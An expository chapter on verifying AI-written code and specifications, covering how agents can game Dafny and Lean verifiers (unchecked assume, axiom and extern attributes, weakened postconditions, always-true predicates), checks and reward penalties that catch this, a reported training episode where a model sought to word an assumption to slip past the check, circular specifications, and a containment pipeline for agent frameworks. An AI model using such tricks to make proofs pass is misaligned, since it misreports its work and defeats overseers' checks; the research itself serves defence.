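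Other constructs have a similar effect. Marking a lemma `{:axiom}` makes Dafny accept it without proof, `{:verify false}` turns off checking for a declaration, and `{:extern}` leaves the implementation to outside code that Dafny does not check. All of these have legitimate uses, such as stating facts about hardware or libraries that the verifier cannot check.

An agent can also change what Dafny has to prove. It can weaken a postcondition, add a precondition that excludes the difficult inputs, or alter code that it was only supposed to annotate. More subtly, it can leave the clauses alone and rewrite a definition they depend on. If it redefines `Sorted` as always true, the postcondition `Sorted(b)` guarantees nothing. The resulting specification is as empty as one that was trivial from the start, but a reviewer can compare it with the original.

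### Checking the file against the original

Models usually return the whole program, not just the new annotations, so unwanted changes are easy to miss. In an example from *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026), a model asked to annotate a loop also changed the line before it from `b := a+1` to `b := a`. To catch such changes, the tool uses Dafny's own parser to strip the annotations from the model's answer, then requires the remaining program to match the original in everything but layout.

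DafnyPro also deletes invariants that Dafny cannot prove, in case the rest are enough to complete the proof, and gives the model eight general proof hints written by an expert. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and up to ten attempts, it solved 86.2% of DafnyBench. The hints contributed about 10 percentage points and the deletions about 3. Another 3.6 points came from repairing 70 benchmark programs that a cruder method of stripping annotations had left unable to compile.

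If the stripping step removes added assumptions along with the other annotations, comparing the code won't reveal them. AxDafny therefore scans for `assume` and the three attributes above, and checks that the original `requires` and `ensures` clauses remain. Checking only that the original clauses remain would allow an extra precondition, so the benchmark scoring separately forbids any change to the given specification. A second model checks for tricks that the fixed rules miss, such as a predicate rewritten to be always true.

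A scan catches only the forbidden constructs on its list. *TLA-Verus* (2026), which works with Rust programs, lists ways to disguise them, such as importing Verus's `admit` command under another name or hiding `assume(false)` in a macro. Its checks reject any such construct that was not in the original task, so the task's own trusted assumptions are allowed.

Lean can list the axioms a finished theorem depends on. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for building verified Lean repositories, accepts a theorem only if all of those axioms are on an approved list. This check rejected 368 results. However, an agent can also cheat without adding an axiom, for example by proving a theorem about one function while the program runs another, and Vero needs a separate check for that.

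### Training against the verifier

In the reinforcement-learning projects of the previous section, models could earn rewards for weak specifications. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, hold the specification fixed and train the model inside the verify-and-repair loop. It can run Dafny, execute its code and revise for up to 20 turns. Each submission then receives this score:

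s = Ω − 1 (if the specification changed) − 3 (if the proof bypasses an obligation) + 2 (if it verifies and passes both checks)

Ω is the weighted share, from 0 to 1, of the proof obligations that the submission meets. The software counts these obligations before the model starts, so the model cannot raise its score by adding easy ones, such as the invariant `true`. If `Largest` counted as two postconditions, the first draft above would get 0.5 for proving `m in a`, instead of 0 under a pass-or-fail reward. If every attempt in a group scores 0, every score equals the group average and the model learns nothing from them.

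| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, with both checks passed | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission at all | −1.5 |
| Bypassed proof obligation | −2 or less |

Training raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate at writing code and proof together from 66.1% to 93.5% on 124 DafnyBench programs kept out of training. With a pass-or-fail reward instead, the same setup reached only 71.0%. When the model had to write only the annotations, the two rewards produced similar success rates, at 76.7% and 75.2%. In both code-writing runs, a second model that Ma, Zhang and colleagues had trained on annotations alone rewrote the proof in each submission, and the better result was kept. Without this second model, the success rate fell from 93.5% to 88.7%.

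The researchers chose the best version of the model by its score on the same 124 programs, so these figures are probably somewhat too high. Claude Opus 4.7, which did not have this training, scored higher, with 97.6% on code with proof and 95.4% on the annotation task. The 95.4% is higher than AxDafny's DafnyBench score, but it comes from 129 programs rather than the full 782.

Early in training, between 10% and 45% of submissions, depending on model size, failed the checks for a changed specification or a bypassed proof. For the largest model, this share fell to nearly zero. In one training episode, the model identified that the specification was impossible to satisfy and inserted an unchecked assumption, and Dafny reported every obligation as proved. After the penalty, the model wrote in its next turn about whether a differently worded assumption would get past the check. The low failure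 rate therefore covers only the tricks the check can detect.

### When a person writes only the specification

*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) takes this division of labour to its limit with a specification language, also called Djinnlang, that has no executable code. A translator turns each specification into Dafny definitions and empty slots, which an agent fills with the implementation and proofs. The paper's opening example specifies the largest element of a non-empty list, using the same two clauses as `Largest`.

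The agent also has to prove two facts about the specification itself. Write pre(x) for the precondition and q(x, o) for "output o is acceptable for input x":

pre(x) ∧ q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂) ⟹ o₁ = o₂

pre(x) ⟹ ∃o: q(x, o)

Together these mean that every permitted input has exactly one acceptable output, so the agent has no choice about what the program returns. "Every element is at most m" fails the first test, because both 5 and 6 are acceptable for [1, 5]. But "the larger of 0 and the greatest element" passes both tests, even though it is wrong when every element is negative. A specification with a contradictory precondition would also pass both, because pre(x) would never be true.

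To check the agent's work, Henniger and colleagues regenerate the specification from the person's source file, so tampering with the Dafny copy has no effect. The agent's file must contain every regenerated obligation word for word, apart from the bodies the agent fills in. A scan then rejects `assume`, `{:axiom}`, `{:extern}` and anything that begins with `{:verify`. Dafny checks the proofs only after the file passes both of these tests.

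Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each wrote a Sudoku solver, a file compressor and an interpreter for a small programming language, and each proved all 256 proof obligations. GPT-6 Astra took 33 minutes and cost under $50 at list prices, including a round of optimisation, while Claude took about 21 hours and cost $1,026. But Claude's programs were much faster. After optimisation, its solver finished the hard Sudoku puzzles in 0.13 seconds, against 48 seconds for GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6 Astra's first version of the compressor crashed when it ran out of stack space, although Dafny had verified it.

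The person doesn't have to write the proofs but still has to write long, detailed specifications. The three specifications total 317 lines, almost as many as the 335 lines of code in GPT-6 Astra's first versions, which needed another 949 lines of proof. The person also has to specify every detail of the output, even the wording of error messages. People can misread the notation because it looks like ordinary code. For example, an `if` without an `else` leaves the output unspecified when the condition is false.

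Trying to prove code correct can expose some mistakes in the specification. While the researchers were writing Djinnlang's compiler in Djinnlang itself, four errors in the draft specification showed up as obligations that nobody could prove. Failed proofs would not reveal a clear and consistent specification of the wrong behaviour. They can also be hard to interpret, since a timeout may mean that the specification is impossible to satisfy, the proof is difficult or the model is too weak. The trial is a weak test of how well people handle these problems, because language models wrote the three specifications and the researchers checked them.

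In Wesselink and colleagues' method, Claude drafts the specification from a published algorithm and a person reviews it. Once the person approves it, software locks the specification and every definition it depends on. Reviewing a specification is less work than writing one, but the reviewer has to notice anything the draft leaves out.

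## What happens when the specification writer sees the implementation

An agent writing a missing specification can often see the code. The code provides useful details about array bounds, special cases and variable names, but it may also contain the mistake that the specification should catch.

### The circularity argument

Take the faulty `Largest` from the first section, which starts with `m := 0`, and delete its `ensures` clauses. A model that works out the missing clauses from the loop could reasonably write these:

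```dafny
  ensures m >= 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures m == 0 || m in a
```

Each clause is one of the loop's invariants with i equal to |a|, its value when the loop exits, so Dafny has almost nothing left to prove and accepts the method. Together the clauses amount to the specification derived from the implementation in the first section, "the larger of 0 and the greatest element", and contain the same mistake.

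The general argument is easier to state in the notation of Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* Let Beh(I) be the behaviour of an implementation I, meaning the pairs of inputs and outputs it can produce. Beh(S) and Beh(R) are the pairs that the specification S and the requirement R allow. A successful proof establishes

Beh(I) ⊆ Beh(S)

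but people want to know whether Beh(I) ⊆ Beh(R). The proof settles that only if Beh(S) ⊆ Beh(R), which means that the specification allows nothing the requirement forbids. If a model infers S from I, the proof will succeed for right and wrong code alike, and nothing connects S to R. The proof then mostly confirms that I does what I does.

A standard definition of specification inference is circular. *Specification Inference for Evolving Systems* (2023) defines a program's specification at a given point as a set of assertions that hold there in every execution. A tool that satisfies this definition will always produce a specification that the program meets, whatever the program does.

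The proof still shows that the three clauses describe the loop accurately for every list, and Dafny would reject a clause based on a misreading of the code. But the proof cannot reveal a mistake that the code and the specification share. For the same reason, *SpecGuard* (2026), a tool that checks whether a coding task's tests agree with its description, hides the tests from the model that writes the specification. A specification based on a corrupted test would repeat the test's error.

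### When present behaviour is what matters

When people need to know what a program does now, right or wrong, the code is the proper source. Feathers, in *Characterization Testing*, describes a way to record the behaviour of old code that nobody fully understands. The programmer writes a test with a dummy expected value, runs it, and replaces the dummy value with the actual result. If a later rewrite changes that result, the test fails. Feathers once fixed what looked like a bug, and users who depended on the old behaviour complained.

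Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, do something similar with proofs about C programs. A language model proposes a specification for the old version of a function, and a verifier must prove that the old version meets it. The verifier then uses the specification to check the new version. In their example, the old version of a function that shrinks a box reduces its width by 2 but forgets the height, and the new version fixes this. The calling code reads only the width. The inferred specification therefore fixes the width and leaves the height open. If C(x) is the set of outputs that it allows for input x, the argument has two steps:

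old(x) ∈ C(x)

every output in C(x) has the same width as new(x)

The old and new versions therefore agree on the width, so the change cannot affect the caller. The specification comes from one program and the conclusion concerns another, so the argument isn't circular. But the conclusion is only that the width has not changed. The proof would succeed even if both versions should have subtracted 3.

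An inferred specification can also help a person notice what the code does. Someone reading the clause `m == 0 || m in a` is likely to ask why 0 should be an answer for a list that does not contain it. *claimcheck* (2026) automates this kind of review. One model translates a specification into plain English without seeing the requirement, so that it cannot read the intended meaning into the formula, and a second model compares the translation with the requirement.

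### Why a copied specification is the easiest to prove

Wang and colleagues tested how the choice of input affects the specifications that models write. They used ACSL, a language for writing specifications as comments in C programs, and Frama-C, a verifier that computes weakest preconditions much like Dafny's verifier. Their dataset contains 1,403 human-written solutions to 500 programming-contest problems. 903 of the solutions give wrong answers, and the other 500 are correct. The programs average 33 lines, and almost four in five contain loops.

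GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro each wrote specifications for the correct programs from three inputs: the code alone, the English requirement with the code, and the requirement with only the function's signature (its name and the types of its inputs and result). A specification counted as verified if Frama-C proved every obligation within 30 seconds. The table combines the three models' results, with the breakdown calculated from the paper's counts.

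| Input | All programs | No branches or loops | Branches, no loops | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 22.73% | 61.1% | 61.6% | 12.2% |
| Requirement and code | 18.47% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 8.0% |
| Requirement and signature | 9.27% | 54.2% | 31.6% | 0.4% |

Adding the requirement made verification less likely, and one of the contest problems shows why. It defines a rhombus of order 1 as a single cell, and a rhombus of order n as the rhombus of order n − 1 plus every cell that shares a side with it. The program correctly computes the number of cells as 2n(n − 1) + 1.

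When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it wrote a postcondition with the same formula. Frama-C then had to prove that 2n(n − 1) + 1 equals itself. When GPT-5.5 also saw the requirement, it followed the recursive definition:

rc(1) = 1

rc(n) = rc(n − 1) + 4(n − 1)

The postcondition became "the result equals rc(n)", and the proof now needs induction. If the formula holds for n − 1, then

rc(n) = 2(n − 1)(n − 2) + 1 + 4(n − 1) = 2n(n − 1) + 1

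This is one line of algebra for a person, but Frama-C and its solvers could not complete the induction automatically, so verification failed.

Suppose the programmer had typed 2n(n + 1) + 1, which gives 5 cells instead of 1 for a rhombus of order 1. A specification copied from the code would repeat the mistake and verify just as easily, while the recursive specification would rule it out. The specification that failed to verify is therefore the more useful of the two. It could still be wrong, because no tool checked the model's step from "cells that share a side" to 4(n − 1).

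The preconditions also differ. The recursive specification limits n to between 1 and 100. The copied one allows everything from 0 to 32,768, the largest n for which the answer fits in a 32-bit integer. That upper limit comes from the machine's arithmetic rather than from the rhombus problem.

On programs with loops, only 5 of 1,179 attempts succeeded when the model saw just the signature, because Frama-C needs loop invariants and a model can hardly write invariants for a loop it has never seen. On programs without branches or loops, signature-only input led to 78 of 144 verified, close to the 88 for code alone. Much of the drop in success from hiding the code thus comes from missing proof annotations, which another agent could add later with the code in view.

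Work on Python supports this reading. In *Beyond Postconditions*, Richter and Wehrheim (2025) gave models a function's signature, documentation and surrounding context but hid its body. The models wrote only preconditions and postconditions, and automatic verifiers then searched for inputs that violated them. Richter and Wehrheim found the results good enough to tell buggy programs from correct ones.

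A close match between specification and code makes the proof easy, whichever was written first. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a Lean benchmark, shows this with a function that should return true exactly when a list is a palindrome and its sum is at most w. Given a specification that stated this condition directly, GPT-4o copied it into the code and proved the result by expanding definitions. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the proof "reduces to reflexivity", meaning that both sides are already identical. Copying the specification into the code spoils a benchmark but does not harm the program if the specification is right, whereas copying from the code into the specification is dangerous.

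Making a specification look less like code can also make it too weak. Thakur and colleagues rewrote the palindrome condition as four implications, and GPT-4o's proof then failed. But two of the four are contrapositives of the other two ("if the list is not a palindrome, the result is not true" means the same as "if the result is true, the list is a palindrome"), and a function that always returned false would satisfy them all.

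### Faulty programs that pass

Wang and colleagues then gave the models the requirement and each of the 903 faulty programs, without mentioning that the code was wrong. A faithful specification must make verification of a faulty program fail. The three models produced 1,730 specifications with valid syntax, and Frama-C accepted the faulty program under 185 of them, or 10.7%.

That rate looks low partly because Frama-C rarely accepted anything. With the same kind of input, it accepted 277 specifications for correct programs, so 40% of all its approvals were for faulty ones. The share was 53% for GPT-5.4-mini and 21% for GPT-5.5. The benchmark contains almost twice as many faulty programs as correct ones, which raises these shares. False approvals were also most common where proofs are easy. They made up 29% of the valid specifications for faulty programs without branches or loops, but only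 1% for those with nested loops, where almost every proof failed.

To find out what the specifications were worth, the researchers turned them into runtime checks and ran each faulty program on up to 40 contest tests. They favoured tests on which the program gives a wrong answer. Two rates decide the classification:

wrong results accepted = wrong results that pass the checks / all wrong results

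right results rejected = right results that fail the checks / all right results

| Class | Frama-C's verdict on the faulty program | Wrong results accepted | Right results rejected | Specifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rejected | Under 60% | Any | 676 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 60% or more | Any | 368 |
| Weak | Accepted | 60% or more | At most 10% | 74 |
| Misled | Accepted | Under 60%, or any if the next column applies | Over 10% | 111 |
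| Other | Rejected in all these cases | Unclear | Unclear | 501 |

Wang and colleagues call a specification "misled" if it is derived from the implementation and follows the faulty code. Misled specifications outnumber weak ones by 111 to 74, and the researchers conclude that aligning the specification with the error is a bigger danger than specifying too little.

However, the automatic rule for this distinction is hard to justify. A specification that exactly restates the faulty code accepts every wrong result the code produces, so the rule would class it as weak. After a successful proof, a failed runtime check more likely means that the precondition excluded that input, or that the prover and the runtime checker handle something differently.

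The researchers' own reading of 150 specifications, 50 from each model, provides better support. Frama-C had accepted the faulty program in 75 of these cases, and the researchers judged 48 of those specifications to be misled and 27 weak, which is similar to the automatic proportions. Their judgments agreed only moderately with the automatic rules on individual cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.51 and 0.57 for the three models, and between 0.67 and 0.72 without the "other" cases. Since the researchers used this sample to choose the thresholds, agreement on new cases could be lower.

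The "other" group contains specifications that the runtime checks could not settle, because too few tests ran or too many timed out. GPT-5.5 wrote 303 of the 501, and it tends to use helper functions and axioms that are difficult to execute. Many of these specifications may be good. Among GPT-5.5's 50 hand-checked specifications, readers judged 15 correct, but only 7 met the automatic rules for "correct". The main result, that about a quarter of the faulty programs received a correct specification, is therefore probably too low for GPT-5.5. However, the rule for "correct" does not test whether a specification also rejects right results, so a specification that no result can satisfy could count as correct.

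A model can see faulty code and still judge it well. Wang and colleagues also tested HoarePrompt, a method in which a model describes the program's state in English step by step and then decides, without a proof, whether the code meets the requirement. With GPT-5.5, HoarePrompt approved 87.5% of 200 correct programs and 6.4% of 357 faulty ones, whereas GPT-5.5's formal specifications led to approval of 25.2% of all the correct programs and 3.7% of all the faulty ones.

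### Does seeing the code cause the error?

Wang and colleagues always showed the models the faulty code alongside the requirement. They had no comparison group that saw only the requirement, so their study cannot show how many of the 111 misled specifications resulted from seeing the code. Experiments on ordinary software tests do include this comparison, and a test's expected output serves much the same purpose as a postcondition.

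Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write Python programs and kept the programs that gave wrong answers on some inputs. Each model then wrote tests under different conditions. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written in the same conversation as the code.

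Showing models the faulty code along with the description lowered bug detection by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. Models that saw both did only 1.9 points better than models that saw the code alone, a difference that was not statistically significant for any of the five. Detection was still more than 13 points below the description-only result when the models were asked to reason step by step or to question their own tests afterwards. The tests covered similar proportions of the code in each case, so the researchers suspect that the drop came from the tests' expected outputs.

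An earlier study, *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), reports a model making this mistake. When asked to judge a correct test, the model called it wrong because the method "is expected to return -2", a value that came from the buggy code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that researchers often judge generated tests by whether they pass and how much code they cover, which rewards a test that repeats the fault.

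*FM-Agent* (2026) gives a similar example with specifications, using a function from a C compiler that Anthropic generated with its coding tool Claude Code. The specification that Claude Code wrote from the function's body included the function's bug, while one based on the code that calls the function was correct. Callers show what the rest of the program requires of the function, although they can also contain bugs.

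The models in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiments missed three-quarters of the faults even when they couldn't see the code. Each model had already got these tasks wrong when working from the same description, so it may have misread the description twice. Hiding the code removes only one source of shared error.

### Asking the model to begin with the requirement

An easy response is to have the model think about the requirement before it looks at the code. Wang and colleagues built a workflow called RULER to try this. In the first stage, the model sees only the requirement and works out the expected preconditions and postconditions. In the second, it also receives the code and writes the complete ACSL specification. An optional repair loop returns Frama-C's output to the model for up to three rounds. Another model acts as judge and can end the loop even if verification has failed, since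 faulty code should fail.

The table shows how many of the 903 faulty programs received a specification that the automatic rules classed as correct.

| Model | Basic prompt | RULER, two stages | RULER with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 | 220 | 291 |
| GPT-5.5 | 235 | 256 | 251 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 219 | 204 | 257 |
| Total | 676 | 680 | 799 |

Starting from the requirement made almost no difference overall, but on correct programs it reduced the number verified from 277 to 248. Repair raised the total for faulty programs to 799, mainly by fixing syntax. The number of valid specifications grew from 1,730 to 2,205, but the proportion classed as correct fell from 39% to 36%. GPT-5.5 did best after one round of repair and then got worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that further repair can move a specification towards the faulty code, because the model cannot tell whether a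 proof failed because the specification is wrong or because the code is.

RULER separates the requirement from the code only by the order of the prompts, so the model can still abandon its first-stage conclusions once it has the code and an error message to eliminate. The models also ran with thinking mode turned off. A model that reasons at length might stick to the requirement better, although step-by-step reasoning did not help in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiments.

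Wang and colleagues did not test a locked specification, in which software freezes the preconditions and postconditions after the first stage and the model can add only proof annotations once it sees the code. RULER's results are evidence against relying on instructions alone, but they do not show how well enforcing the separation in software would work.

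## A complete pipeline with an information barrier

Wang and colleagues' RULER relied on the order of its prompts to keep the requirement and the code apart. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a pipeline that enforces the separation in software, so the step that writes the safety property never receives the code. The pipeline as a whole reads the source of an agent program and produces a Dafny specification, a formal model of the program and a refinement proof. It is meant to guarantee that the program around a language model carries out only permitted actions, whatever the language model outputs.

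They applied it to PocketFlow, a framework for building agents. According to its documentation, PocketFlow is 100 lines long and represents an agent as a graph, called a flow. Each node does one task. When a node finishes, it emits an action, and PocketFlow follows the edge labelled with that action to the next node. Moon and Varshney's policy has three rules: the agent may read files only inside its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps.

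### Refinement in a two-state example

`Largest` takes a list, returns a number and stops, so a precondition and a postcondition are enough to specify it. An agent framework keeps taking actions, and the policy must hold throughout. Its specification is therefore an abstract formal model, which defines the possible starting states and the permitted steps, plus a safety predicate that must be true in every state. A more detailed formal model describes how the program works. The refinement proof shows that every step of the detailed model matches a permitted step of the abstract one.

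*IronFleet* (Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, 2015) used this approach in Dafny to verify systems that run on several machines. The abstract model should be short enough for a sceptical reader to check. In the paper's toy example, machines pass a lock to one another, and the model is just a list of the successive holders, so a reader can easily see that two machines never hold the lock at the same time. *Formal Verification of Systems Software* (Howell and Kapritsos, 2025) teaches the same proof structure to university students.

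Suppose an agent may call a tool only once. The abstract model needs two states, 0 and 1, for the number of calls so far. It starts at 0 and may move to 1 or stay where it is. The detailed model keeps a log of the calls and a flag that records whether the agent has used up its allowance:

```dafny
datatype State = State(log: seq<string>, spent: bool)

// Abstract model: permitted changes in the number of calls
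ghost predicate SpecNext(n: nat, n': nat) {
  n' == n || (n == 0 && n' == 1)
}

// Detailed model
ghost predicate Init(v: State) { v.log == [] && !v.spent }
ghost predicate Next(v: State, v': State) {
  if v.spent then v' == v
  else v'.spent && v.log <= v'.log && |v'.log| == |v.log| + 1
}

// Proof file
ghost function Abstraction(v: State): nat { |v.log| }
ghost predicate Inv(v: State) {
  |v.log| == (if v.spent then 1 else 0)
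}
lemma RefinementInit(v: State)
  requires Init(v)
  ensures Inv(v) && Abstraction(v) == 0
{}
lemma RefinementNext(v: State, v': State)
  requires Inv(v) && Next(v, v')
  ensures Inv(v') && SpecNext(Abstraction(v), Abstraction(v'))
{}
```

Here v is the state before a step and v' is the state after it. Between two lists, `<=` means the first is a prefix of the second. `Abstraction` translates a detailed state into an abstract one by counting the log entries. The proof has three parts.

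The initial states match, because an empty log translates to 0.

Each step of the detailed model matches the abstract model. The first call adds one entry to the log and sets the flag, which translates to the permitted move from 0 to 1. The detailed model rejects later calls without changing anything, so the abstract model stays at 1. Detailed and abstract steps don't have to correspond one to one. In IronFleet, one detailed step may match several abstract steps or none.

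Finally, safety carries over:

Abstraction(v) ≤ 1 ⟹ |v.log| ≤ 1

Every state that the detailed model can reach therefore translates to 0 or 1, and its log has at most one entry.

`Inv` works like a loop invariant. Dafny has to prove `RefinementNext` for every state that meets the precondition, even one the program never reaches. Without `Inv`, those states would include one with "search" in the log and the flag still unset. The next call would take the log from one entry to two, and the abstract model has no step from 1 to 2.

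The PocketFlow proof has the same structure, but its state has more fields, which record the paths of files read, the tools called, the number of steps and a history. The invariant has five clauses, one of which relates the length of the history to the number of steps. The formal model does not restrict which action the language model chooses, so the proof covers every possible choice. Dafny then compiles the verified loop to Python. The guarantee applies only to effects that pass through that loop, and only as far as the formal model describes them.

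### The seven phases

The pipeline is itself a PocketFlow program and starts from a file that defines a flow. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to explore the code and Claude Opus 4.7 to write and reason.

| Phase | What it works from | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| ContainmentSpec | The flow and its source code | A graph of the nodes, with the obligations for each edge |
| InterfaceContract | The source code | A contract giving the types of data that pass in and out of nodes |
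| GenerateSpec | The contract and a template; later also the code | The Dafny files for one path through the graph |
| ValidateSpec | The Dafny files | A pass or fail at each of three gates |
| Verify | Files that passed the gates | Dafny's verdict on the proof |
| ClassifyFailure | A failed proof | A label for the cause |
| ProofRepair | A failed gate or a labelled failure | A revised proof file |

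GenerateSpec, ValidateSpec and Verify run separately for each path. If a gate fails, the pipeline runs ProofRepair and then returns to ValidateSpec, up to a set number of rounds. If the gates pass but Dafny rejects the final proof, ClassifyFailure classifies the failure as a genuinely unproved obligation, a missing annotation or an error in the formal model.

Only GenerateSpec and ProofRepair write Dafny, and ProofRepair may edit only the proof file. This blocks the easiest ways of getting approval, such as weakening the safety predicate or removing an awkward action from the detailed model. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a similar safeguard in a pipeline that translates Python programs into Dafny. Its checks prevent the agent from changing the translated program while it searches for a proof.

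The restriction also prevents repair from correcting a mistake in the locked files. If a wrong property makes the proof impossible, the pipeline uses up its rounds and stops, but if it makes the proof easy, the pipeline never enters repair.

Besides hints for the solver, PocketFlow's proof file contains the translation from detailed to abstract states, which Moon and Varshney list among the things a user has to trust. An agent in the two-state example could rewrite `Abstraction` to return 0 for every state. The initial states would still match, and every step, including a tenth tool call, would translate to "stay at 0", which the abstract model permits. The last part of the proof prevents this because it requires a conclusion about the real log, and knowing that 0 is at most 1 implies nothing about the log's length. This protection works because the final theorem, which is about the detailed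 model, is stated outside the file that repair can edit.

### What the barrier guarantees

GenerateSpec has two steps, and the information barrier applies to the first. There, the language model derives the property from the interface contract and a trusted template alone. The template has fixed fields for files read, tools called and steps taken. The pipeline then locks the property so that the second step, which receives both the property and the code, cannot weaken the property's requirements while building the rest of the formal model.

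Freezing the property prevents later changes to it. In ATLAS, Bakšys and colleagues freeze the property and then generate the Dafny code. PocketFlow's code already existed, so a specification writer who could see it could copy its behaviour into the property before the freeze.

Moon and Varshney express the barrier as an equation:

MI(P; I | R, θ) = 0

- P is the property that the first step writes.
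- I is the implementation.
- R is the contract and the template together. (In the previous section, R stood for the requirement.)
- θ is the language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.
- MI is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The bar means "given", so here it measures how much I would tell someone about P if they already knew R and θ.

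Written out, with H for uncertainty, the left side is

MI(P; I | R, θ) = H(P | R, θ) − H(P | I, R, θ)

Moon and Varshney treat P as a deterministic function of R and θ, so knowing both leaves no uncertainty about P, and both terms are 0. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which would leave some uncertainty. The equation still holds if the random choices don't depend on the code, because the two terms are then equal.

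The equation is correct, but it leaves out anything about the code that reaches the property through R or θ. Both are possible routes.

The pipeline extracts the contract from the source. If the contract contained the entire source, the equation would still hold, because someone who knew R would already know I and have nothing more to learn. The property depends on how little the contract contains, which the equation does not measure. For `Largest`, a contract with only the types of the input and result would reveal nothing about the mistake, but one with the remark "m starts at 0" would pass the mistake on.

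Some details of the program get through the barrier. Moon and Varshney print part of a specification written behind the barrier for a flow that retrieves documents. It refers to a node named `ReadDocNode`, and a comment mentions `docs_read`, a variable in the flow. Both names come from the program, so the contract presumably supplied them. Names like these are harmless and probably necessary, since a language model can't write rules for a node that its input doesn't mention. But names can also be informative, and a misleading one could lead to a wrong property.

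The Pocket Flow source code is public, and its introduction is available in several languages, so Claude may have learned parts of the code in training. Nobody has measured whether it did. The equation would hold either way, because it takes the weights θ as known. A test on private code would at least remove the possibility that Claude had seen the code in training.

Zero mutual information also doesn't show whether the property is strong or correct. A step that always wrote "true" would satisfy the equation, and so would one that misread the contract and wrote the wrong rule.

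The barrier does prevent the property from repeating a coding error that appears in neither the contract nor the model's memory. For instance, an off-by-one mistake in the middle of PocketFlow's loop is unlikely to show up in a list of types. Moon and Varshney say that the barrier rules out "tautological" specifications, by which they mean ones derived from the implementation. It does rule out direct copying in the first step, but it does not rule out specifications that are always true.

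### Three gates before the final proof

ValidateSpec tests the Dafny files before the final proof attempt, and all three gates must pass.

The first gate is a basic check that Dafny can parse the files and that their types are consistent, within 30 seconds.

The second looks for a vacuous proof, adapting a method from model checking. The pipeline copies the proof file, reduces the invariant in the copy to a minimal clause requiring the state to be well-formed, and empties the bodies of the lemmas. Dafny must reject this copy. If Dafny accepted it, the obligations would be so weak that a proof with almost no content could meet them.

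In the two-state example, the lemma bodies are already empty, so gutting the file only replaces `Inv` with "true". The proof must then cover the state where the log contains "search" and the flag is unset, so it fails, as it should. If `SpecNext` had permitted any change in the number of calls, the gutted proof of `RefinementNext` would succeed, and the gate would correctly report a problem.

For the third gate, a language model introduces a plausible modelling error into the proof file, and Dafny must reject that version too. In the example, the altered `Abstraction` might return the log's length plus one. An empty log would then translate to 1 instead of 0, so `RefinementInit` would fail. Moon and Varshney adapted this idea from the mutation testing in *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024).

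Both gates depend on Dafny failing to prove something, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to the specification. A difficult proof may need the hints in its lemma bodies even if the specification is weak. Emptying the bodies would make that proof fail, so the second gate would pass.

The second gate can also make the opposite error and reject a specification that does constrain behavior. Suppose the detailed model has no flag and instead checks the log directly, adding an entry only if the log is empty. Each step then matches a permitted abstract step without an invariant, because the count goes from 0 to 1 if the log is empty and otherwise stays the same. The gutted proof would succeed, so the gate would reject the specification even though it limits the agent to one call. Moon and Varshney call their gates necessary but not sufficient for a good specification, but this example suggests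 that the second gate isn't strictly necessary either. It tests whether the proof needs its invariant, which is often but not always a sign that the specification constrains behavior.

Neither gate alters the specification or the detailed model. Moon and Varshney introduce the third gate as a way to catch specifications that would also be true of a deliberately unsafe variant. But the error in the altered copy is in the proof about PocketFlow rather than in PocketFlow itself. A version of the framework that let a forbidden tool call through would test the safety predicate more directly. One altered copy also covers only one possible error, which the language model chooses.

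### Four runs, with and without the barrier

To see what the barrier changes, Moon and Varshney added a switch that turns it off. With the barrier off, the property-writing step receives the repository and the earlier exploration results as well as the contract and template. They ran the pipeline on each of two flows, once with the barrier and once without it.

Every path in all four runs passed the three gates, and Dafny proved every final obligation in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (the chunks of text that language models read and write). Turning the barrier off raised token use by 25% to 56%, because the input to the property-writing step was much longer.

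The first flow is an agent that reads files, and the template has fields for what it does. Without the barrier, the specification showed traces of the code: an extra condition on the history, a starting state tied to this flow's first node, and comments that cited lines of the source. Moon and Varshney judged that none of these made it tautological. The specification still constrained the program in much the same way as the one written with the barrier.

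The second flow answers questions by retrieving documents. Its sensitive operation is reading a document, which it should do only if the document is on an approved list. The program keeps the documents it has read in `docs_read` and the approved ones in `allowed_docs`. The template has neither field, and its closest match is the pair for tools, `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools`.

Behind the barrier, the language model used the tool fields to stand for documents. Its specification said that whenever the flow reaches `ReadDocNode`, the list grows by one entry d, which must be approved:

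tool_calls′ = tool_calls + [d], where d ∈ allowed_tools

(The prime marks the value after the step.) Without the barrier, the language model could see that `docs_read` was a separate variable and that the flow had no list of approved tools. It left the tool field alone at every node:

tool_calls′ = tool_calls

The safety predicate contains the same rule in both versions, that every recorded call must be on the approved list:

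∀i: 0 ≤ i < |tool_calls| ⟹ tool_calls[i] ∈ allowed_tools

Suppose only "handbook" is approved, but a faulty framework lets the agent read "handbook" and then "payroll". The two formal models would represent this as follows.

| | With the barrier | Without the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| `tool_calls` at the start | [] | [] |
| After "handbook" | ["handbook"] | [] |
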